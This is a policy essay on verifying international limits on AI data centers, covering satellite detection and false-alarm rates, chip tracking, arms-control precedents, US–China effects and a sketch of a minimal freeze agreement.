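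Studies have automated parts of the task. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) divides the country into hexagons averaging roughly 1,770 square kilometers and examines those with known data centers. A program sorted the unclear ones using only transmission lines, substations, power plants and regional generating capacity. In total, 40 hexagons were classified as having very large data centers, 151 were classified as not having them, and 3 remained uncertain. A similar program might suggest which regions to search first, but each hexagon is larger than Greater London. The program may also have misclassified some hexagons that it did not mark as uncertain, so the 3 uncertain cases don't measure its error rate.

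*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) addresses the different problem of deciding which data centers are meant for AI. Its program learns from confirmed AI sites without assuming that every other site is not for AI, which is sensible because a lack of evidence often means only that the owner has published little. But the program relies on public disclosures, and the study calls it an "evidence-enrichment screen" rather than a definite classifier.

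*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* did use images, but they were examined by eye and at addresses already known from commercial records. It warns that some sites may be too new to appear in the images. All three studies start from data centers that someone has already reported. There seems to be no published test of a program that searches a region for unreported data centers, measuring both how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

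### How many false alarms a search would raise

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it is looking for something rare. Suppose a country has 20,000 industrial buildings large enough to hold a forbidden data center, excluding declared data centers, and 10 of them do hold one. A program flags 90 percent of the hidden data centers (its hit rate) and 2 percent of the other buildings (its false-alarm rate). These assumed numbers are fairly generous to the program.

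The program flags 9 of the 10 hidden data centers and about 400 of the other 19,990 buildings. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any one flagged building is a hidden data center:

hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 9 ÷ (9 + 400) ≈ 2.2%

The alarm makes the building 44 times as likely to be an undeclared facility, but it almost certainly still isn't one. No government could accuse another on that basis, but it could buy a 30-centimeter image of each flagged building for roughly $300,000 to $1.3 million in total. The table adds two further checks, again with assumed error rates.

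| Stage | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hidden data centers left | Other buildings left | Chance that a remaining building is a hidden data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | – | – | 10 | 19,990 | 0.05% |
| Automated search | 90% | 2% | 9 | 400 | 2.2% |
| Analysts study sharp images | 90% | 5% | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |
| Analysts watch the site for months | 90% | 10% | 7.3 | 2 | 78% |

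Sharp images would rule out most ordinary warehouses. Archived images would help with the rest by showing whether the cooling equipment was installed when the building was built or suddenly appeared on an old one.

Watching a site for months can show whether it is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* relies on fan streaks and parked cars, the same signs as at Horinger. Thermal images might also show whether a site is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises them as "objective, timestamped proof" that a data center has started operating, but SatVu sells the images and doesn't give an error rate. Analysts also can't tell a data center from a factory by heat alone, so thermal images would be most useful for ruling out buildings that produce hardly any heat.

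If a few cases remained unresolved, the observing government could ask about them privately. The other government might publish photographs or move suspicious equipment into the open while a satellite passed over. A refusal would not prove a violation, since the building might hold an unrelated military secret, but it would be a reason to keep watching.

The table is optimistic because it treats each check's errors as independent. Both the program and the analysts could easily mistake a refrigerated warehouse with rooftop fans for a data center. If the analysts kept 25 percent of the false alarms instead of 5 percent, about 10 false alarms would remain after the final check, and any building left would have only a 42 percent chance of being a hidden data center.

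Each check also discards some real data centers, so by the end the searchers have lost almost 3 of the 10. Studying the flagged buildings further won't recover those sites. Disguise would increase the losses. If the program caught only 30 percent of the hidden sites, at most 3 would reach an analyst.

### What an empty search proves

Bayes' rule also shows how much reassurance a government should take from finding nothing. Suppose it initially sees a 20 percent chance that the other side has one hidden data center. The three checks together would find such a site 73 percent of the time. If every suspicious building turns out to be innocent, the remaining chance is

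(0.20 × 0.27) ÷ (0.20 × 0.27 + 0.80) ≈ 6%

If disguise cuts the program's hit rate to 30 percent, the three checks together would find the site only 24 percent of the time. After an empty search, the chance that the site exists would still be about 16 percent, barely different from the government's earlier estimate.

Repeating the search would help find a site that the program missed by bad luck, such as one hidden by clouds, but not one that consistently looks like something else. Searching for sites still under construction would probably help more, since observers would have months to notice one.

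### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states should concentrate on tracking AI chips, mainly because a violator could divide its chips among many small sites and train one model across them. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide it. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips, and a state could afford to use them this way even if dividing the chips made training 30 percent more expensive. Hiding a cluster has become easier since they wrote in 2024, because at Colossus 2's computing capacity per megawatt, the same capacity needs only about 4 megawatts.

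If each of twenty sites had just a 5 percent chance of being discovered, and those chances were independent, observers would find at least one site 64 percent of the time. But sites with the same design would probably all escape notice for the same reason. Even if a government found one site, it would have evidence of only a 6-megawatt violation, which the other side could dismiss as a mistake.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement would regulate. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power was used for work other than AI, a share that has probably fallen a lot since. Inspecting every data center would therefore waste effort and might expose classified government networks. This is a good objection to inspecting data centers, but satellites can photograph them without anyone's permission.

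They also argue that the chip supply chain is narrow. They count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips, compared with about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, by a 2023 estimate. Watching a few factories is easier than searching a country, but satellites can't count the chips that leave the factories.

Chip records can put an upper limit on how much computing power is hidden, which satellite images can't. Harack and colleagues explain that if outsiders know the total supply of chips, every chip they find in a declared data center leaves one fewer for secret ones. Suppose a country has an estimated 2 million H100-equivalents and its declared sites account for 1.8 million. If the estimate is right, its hidden sites can have at most 200,000. But if the true total could be 20 percent higher than the estimate, the limit rises to 600,000.

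Current estimates for China are less precise than that. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which could fill a data center of more than a gigawatt even at Colossus 2's density. Secret domestic production would widen the range further.

Scher and Thiergart recommend that states monitor both chips and data center construction, and the two compensate for each other's weaknesses. Chip records might show that 200,000 H100-equivalents are missing, but not where they are. At Colossus 2's density, they would need about 170 megawatts. A state could put them in one large data center, which satellites would have a fair chance of finding, or in 40 small ones that each looked like any other industrial building.

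## The case for and against starting with limits that need no inspectors

Governments that want an international limit on AI could begin with one that satellites can check, and negotiate stronger checks later. The argument for this order has five premises:

1. States distrust foreign inspectors.
2. Limits on large, visible installations can do without inspectors.
3. Governments could start such limits soon.
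4. The limits would slow the growth of computing capacity.
5. The delay, and a record of compliance, would make stronger checks easier to agree on.

History supports the first two fairly well. The third and fourth depend on how carefully negotiators write the limit, and the fifth rests mostly on hope.

### Why states refuse inspectors

An agreement to stop an arms race would save both sides money, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side has to see enough to catch the other cheating, but an inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. The two sides can't agree if the access that would reassure one would endanger the other.

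Iraq, for example, had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 war.

Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspectors or other cooperation a "closed deal". Each side relies on its own satellites and spies, so the trade-off disappears, but those sources have to be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the discount for future periods, their model gives the lowest detection rate at which compliance pays:

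detection rate needed = (λ × (G − S) − k) ÷ ((1 − λ) × S)

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and k is the cost of the effort. G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being punished, and S is the total value both sides keep by honoring the deal.

Suppose that S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. To deter a secret effort with a 10 percent chance of success per period, observers need to detect it 33 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, they need to detect it 88 percent of the time. With the error rates assumed for a three-stage satellite search, observers would find a hidden data center 73 percent of the time, or 24 percent if it was well disguised. They could therefore deter the slower effort if the site was not well disguised, but they could not deter the faster one. Better algorithms make a hidden site useful sooner,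 so they raise the detection rate that an agreement needs.

Past arms agreements fit this theory. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to military ones. During the Cold War, talks on an arms freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

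Distrust of inspectors can also be an excuse for refusing a limit. Nixon and Kissinger attached on-site inspection to their offer to limit missiles with multiple warheads because they expected Moscow to refuse. A government that doesn't want a limit won't sign one just because it requires no inspectors.

Governments that want a limit have sometimes accepted inspectors. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, needed them because mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. Negotiators settled on access to one production plant, where a sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. They reached this solution seven years after the talks began. The first premise is therefore a reason to think that doing without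 inspectors could save years, not that inspectors are impossible.

### When civilians use the same technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

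| | Few other uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: states have many ways to verify a limit | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: states need inspectors and often accept them | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons, AI: the "dead zone", where agreements fail |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI systems to differ mainly in their code, which governments won't want to show each other. This is a strong argument against trying to limit military AI alone.

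A limit on every large data center, whatever its purpose, mostly avoids the problem of telling military data centers from commercial ones. The observer still needs to tell a data center from a warehouse. Such a limit resembles the limits on warships, which are among eight cases where Vaynman and Volpe found agreements without cooperative monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers that failed to limit mechanized armies in the 1920s could have banned all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Each side could perhaps have checked the ban by itself, but the economy would have lost the vehicles. A limit on data centers that needs no inspectors would similarly protect military secrets but harm the economy, since it would restrict hospitals and banks along with weapons laboratories.

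Daley warns that better remote analysis also reveals more secrets. Software that can detect a banned training run might also show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computers in a crisis. A rival could store the data and analyze it later with better software. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side less certain and makes it ask for more. Daley therefore argues that stronger monitoring technology can make agreement harder.

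This problem is less serious for satellite images than for the chip and computing records that Daley's scheme relies on. Governments photograph each other's data centers with or without a treaty, so a state gives away little by agreeing to allow it. Declarations give away more, because a list of large data centers with their coordinates could also be used as a list of targets. They could be limited to facts that satellites can confirm, such as location and outdoor cooling equipment. Even a limited declaration would be useful, since omitting any large data center would be a violation.

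### A rush to build before the freeze

Governments could begin watching large data centers now, but methods for checking what the computers inside are doing are much less mature. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on these methods. If governments want an agreement before the methods are ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.

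Negotiations would give companies a reason to build quickly, since anything finished before the freeze would probably stay. Even without a rush, the world's computing capacity would grow almost sevenfold during two years of talks if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

Governments could reduce the rush by setting the cutoff date at the start of the talks. A company that broke ground afterward would risk about $38 billion per gigawatt, but that would deter it only if it believed the talks might succeed. The cutoff also wouldn't stop companies from stockpiling chips for their existing buildings.

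A limit could therefore start soon only if the negotiations were short. That favors a simple rule over an ambitious one, even if the simple rule leaves gaps.

### What a freeze would slow, and what it would cost

NIPP (2026), a US defense think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI like weapons that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology, in which countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This is a good objection to the claim that counting data centers measures military power. It is weaker against a limit meant to slow the growth of one of those inputs, because governments can count large data centers whatever people use them for.

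The harder problem is that a company can decide how to use its remaining capacity, and satellites couldn't show what it chose. IFP says that leading developers now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. During a shortage, a company might turn customers away and keep its research going. The public would then lose useful services while the most advanced models improved almost as fast as before.

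IFP would rather slow only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and move the computers to safety work or practical applications. It calls a ban on new data centers potentially "draconian" because it would also hold back work on other problems. But rivals cannot yet verify each other's compliance with the narrower rule, and IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

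The economic cost of a freeze could be large. Data centers used 4 or 5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects, according to IFP, that they will use between 9 and 17 percent by 2030. A long freeze would prevent much of that growth. The unspent construction money would go elsewhere, so the loss would be the research and services that the unbuilt computers could have provided. Nobody seems to have estimated that loss for a freeze of this kind.

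The United States may restrict some data center construction even without a treaty. IFP reports that 14 states are considering moratoria and that a large majority of Americans oppose having an AI data center in their area. It worries that this opposition will help China. But if the United States is going to restrict construction anyway, it would do better to get a matching restriction from China in return.

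### Unequal effects on the United States and China

The two countries have different strengths, so the same limit would affect them differently.

| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power available | About 10 times China's | | IFP |
| AI computing power produced | 50 to 100 times China's | | IFP |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | | More than twice the US total | IFP |
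| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 1,200 at Colossus 2 | About 480 at Horinger | Epoch AI |

IFP's figure for production may be too high. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the rest of the world made roughly 35 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026, and Huawei isn't China's only producer. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) describe an overall picture similar to IFP's. They rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and China as the leader in energy. But they rate the two sides as equal in AI models, while IFP gives the United States a lead of about eight months.

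A power cap would take away some of China's advantage in electricity, which can partly make up for less efficient chips. Suppose that each country could have 10 gigawatts of IT power:

United States: 10,000 MW × 1,200 = 12 million H100-equivalents

China: 10,000 MW × 480 = 4.8 million H100-equivalents

If both countries reached the cap, the American advantage would shrink from about tenfold to 2.5-fold. But at its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need more than five years to make 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A freeze at current capacity would keep the advantage near tenfold, apart from any gains from new chips.

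NIPP argues that slowing everyone else down helps China, because China is behind. That is plausible for an equal cap that leaves China room to grow, but not for a freeze that preserves the present gap. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably find terms that let China catch up unacceptable, while Beijing would see terms that preserve a decisive American lead as containment.

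Negotiators could set different ceilings for the two countries, as SALT I did for missile launchers, but they would still have to agree on the ratio. Daley thinks monitoring is most attractive when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A leader that expects its advantage to be decisive has little reason to give it up.

A cap on computers within each country's territory also wouldn't cover those its developers use abroad. IFP reports that the White House has asserted that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Satellites couldn't show who was renting those chips.

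### What three proposals need besides satellites

Supporters of an early limit hope it will lead to stronger checks. Two recent proposals describe what those checks might be, and IFP's proposal would prepare for them.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Horinger could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five hours at a third of its peak speed. Sixteen H100 chips, the treaty's threshold for registration, draw about 19 kilowatts. That is less than a fifth of what one modern AI cabinet uses, so satellites could not find them.

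MIRI therefore wants governments to track chips from the factory, gather them in monitored sites and check what they are used for. It also proposes interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. MIRI concedes that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead and sensitive information might leak, but it considers uncontrolled development worse.

In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group calls its recommended course Plan A. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, both countries would declare their computing equipment and pause the training of new models, then resume training under joint rules that make AI research public.

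Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan in which chip factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and either government could eventually halt the chips in a data center remotely. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, guesses that these rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. If he is right, a plan with inspections could cost the economy much less than a ban on construction.

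Plan A would also let computing capacity keep growing. Its designers prefer to restrict algorithms, because a secret project could copy a published algorithm more easily than it could obtain a data center. A building freeze would therefore depart from Plan A rather than serve as its first stage. However, *Additional Research for Plan A* suggests studying a version that mainly limits computing power, which it describes as more enforceable.

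One commenter on the Plan A announcement thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limits that satellites alone can check probably couldn't gain that much time, because a fixed power cap loses much of its effect within a few years.

IFP wants US intelligence agencies to learn where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it, but it doesn't propose a limit on computing power. It calls this monitoring "unilateral", although the methods include spies, intercepted communications and chip sales records as well as satellite and infrared images.

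| Proposal | What it would restrict | What it needs besides satellites |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Chip registration and tracking, monitoring of chip use, inspections, interviews |
| Plan A | Training and algorithms, under joint rules | Registration and inspection of factories, buyers and data centers; remote halting; public research |
| IFP's monitoring | Nothing by itself | Spies, intercepted communications, chip sales records |

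### Would early limits lead to stronger ones?

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, describes how Plan A could begin. The two countries would quickly make a crude stopgap deal, then use it to build a more reliable system. This plan is close to the fifth premise, but it isn't evidence that the sequence would work.

Past agreements give limited support to the idea that limits without inspectors lead to later agreements with them. The naval treaties restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, but they never led to inspections of armies or air forces, and Germany and Japan later abandoned them. SALT I came before the INF Treaty and its inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman trace the Soviet change of mind about inspectors mainly to a new assessment of the military risk, not to trust built under SALT. They credit the American change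 to better-designed inspections.

This suggests that time helps mostly if governments use it to develop checks that reveal less. IFP proposes prizes for verification methods, shared hardware for testing them and a pilot data center that outsiders could verify. A three-year freeze without such work might end with more powerful AI and the same disagreement about inspectors.

An early limit could make matters worse by creating false confidence. Officials might hear that satellites had found no violations and conclude that AI was under control, while companies installed better chips and ran better algorithms in legal buildings. Regular joint reports could reduce this risk by listing what the agreement doesn't check, such as chip upgrades and the purpose of each training run. An expiry date would also force governments to reconsider the limit. Neither measure would help much if politicians wanted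 to claim they had solved the problem.

A building freeze has an advantage over Plan A if the agreement collapses. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns about computers that are kept from dangerous research only by the agreement's rules. A government that broke the agreement could redirect them almost at once, and detection that took several days might come too late. The essay adds that the government could also start using every banned software technique. After a building freeze, the government would have fewer computers to redirect and would usually need at least a year to build a large new data center, but it could still misuse every existing data center.

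### A minimal agreement

An agreement based on these arguments could be short. The numbers below are examples.

| Clause | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Limit | Neither country builds a data center with more than 100 megawatts of outdoor cooling, or adds cooling that takes an existing site above that level. The parties count cooling within two kilometers as one site and assign a fixed capacity to each type and size of fan. Buildings with a finished roof on the cutoff date may open. |
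| Declarations | Within 60 days, each country lists the location and outdoor cooling units of every site above 100 megawatts. |
| Non-interference | Neither country interferes with the other's satellites or hides cooling and power equipment from them. Owners leave this equipment uncovered, even where they normally put it indoors. |
| Disputes | A joint commission receives questions in private. The other country answers within 14 days, and the commission meets within another 30 if the answer doesn't settle the matter. |
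| Expiry | The agreement ends after three years unless both countries renew it. |

The limit applies to every owner and purpose, so the observer doesn't have to identify AI chips or military users. It also restricts ordinary data centers, which makes it expensive. Because the capacities are fixed, most disputes about megawatts would be about the number and type of fans. Owners could still replace old chips in existing buildings, or build many sites just below 100 megawatts.

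The rule about finished roofs would probably help whichever country had more buildings at that stage. The United States currently has most of the very large projects that the freeze would stop. The two governments might therefore need to trade exemptions for particular sites, though each one would weaken the limit.

The dispute clause fills a gap that critics have found in Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A describes how governments can watch and threaten each other's computers, but not how they can settle a disagreement about what to prohibit. A Plan A author replied that flexible bargaining would still be better than the present situation. A freeze on buildings leaves less to argue about, since the parties would define in advance what is prohibited.

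If cooling equipment were the first clear sign of a violation at a site that takes a year to build, it would appear about two months before the site opened. The deadlines add up to 44 days, so the commission could meet in time, but the other government would have only about two weeks left to respond. It would have much longer if it asked about suspicious foundations.

The commission would need ways to settle doubts without visits, such as photographs from the ground. If the suspected country refused to provide them, the other could stop complying and resume building. This threat is credible because it is easy to carry out, but doing so would end the agreement without removing the forbidden data center.

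### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are talking about AI but have shown no public sign of discussing limits on data centers or chip factories. An analysis from Fudan University describes mixed American messages on chip exports around the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Washington wanted to protect its technological lead without losing sales to China. IFP sees the two governments' AI risk dialogue of September 2026 as a chance to prepare common guidelines and discuss verification technology, though these steps would still fall well short of a limit.

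In July, according to IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI developers urged the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their letter did not specify whether this should include physical limits.

Broader initiatives have focused on oversight and testing. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports that the Paris Call sets no common risk limits and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

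On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework would have independent oversight, but the reported appeal doesn't mention limits on construction or power. An earlier UN brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. But the methods it describes, controlling the movement of AI hardware and changing its design, would need much more cooperation than satellite observation does.
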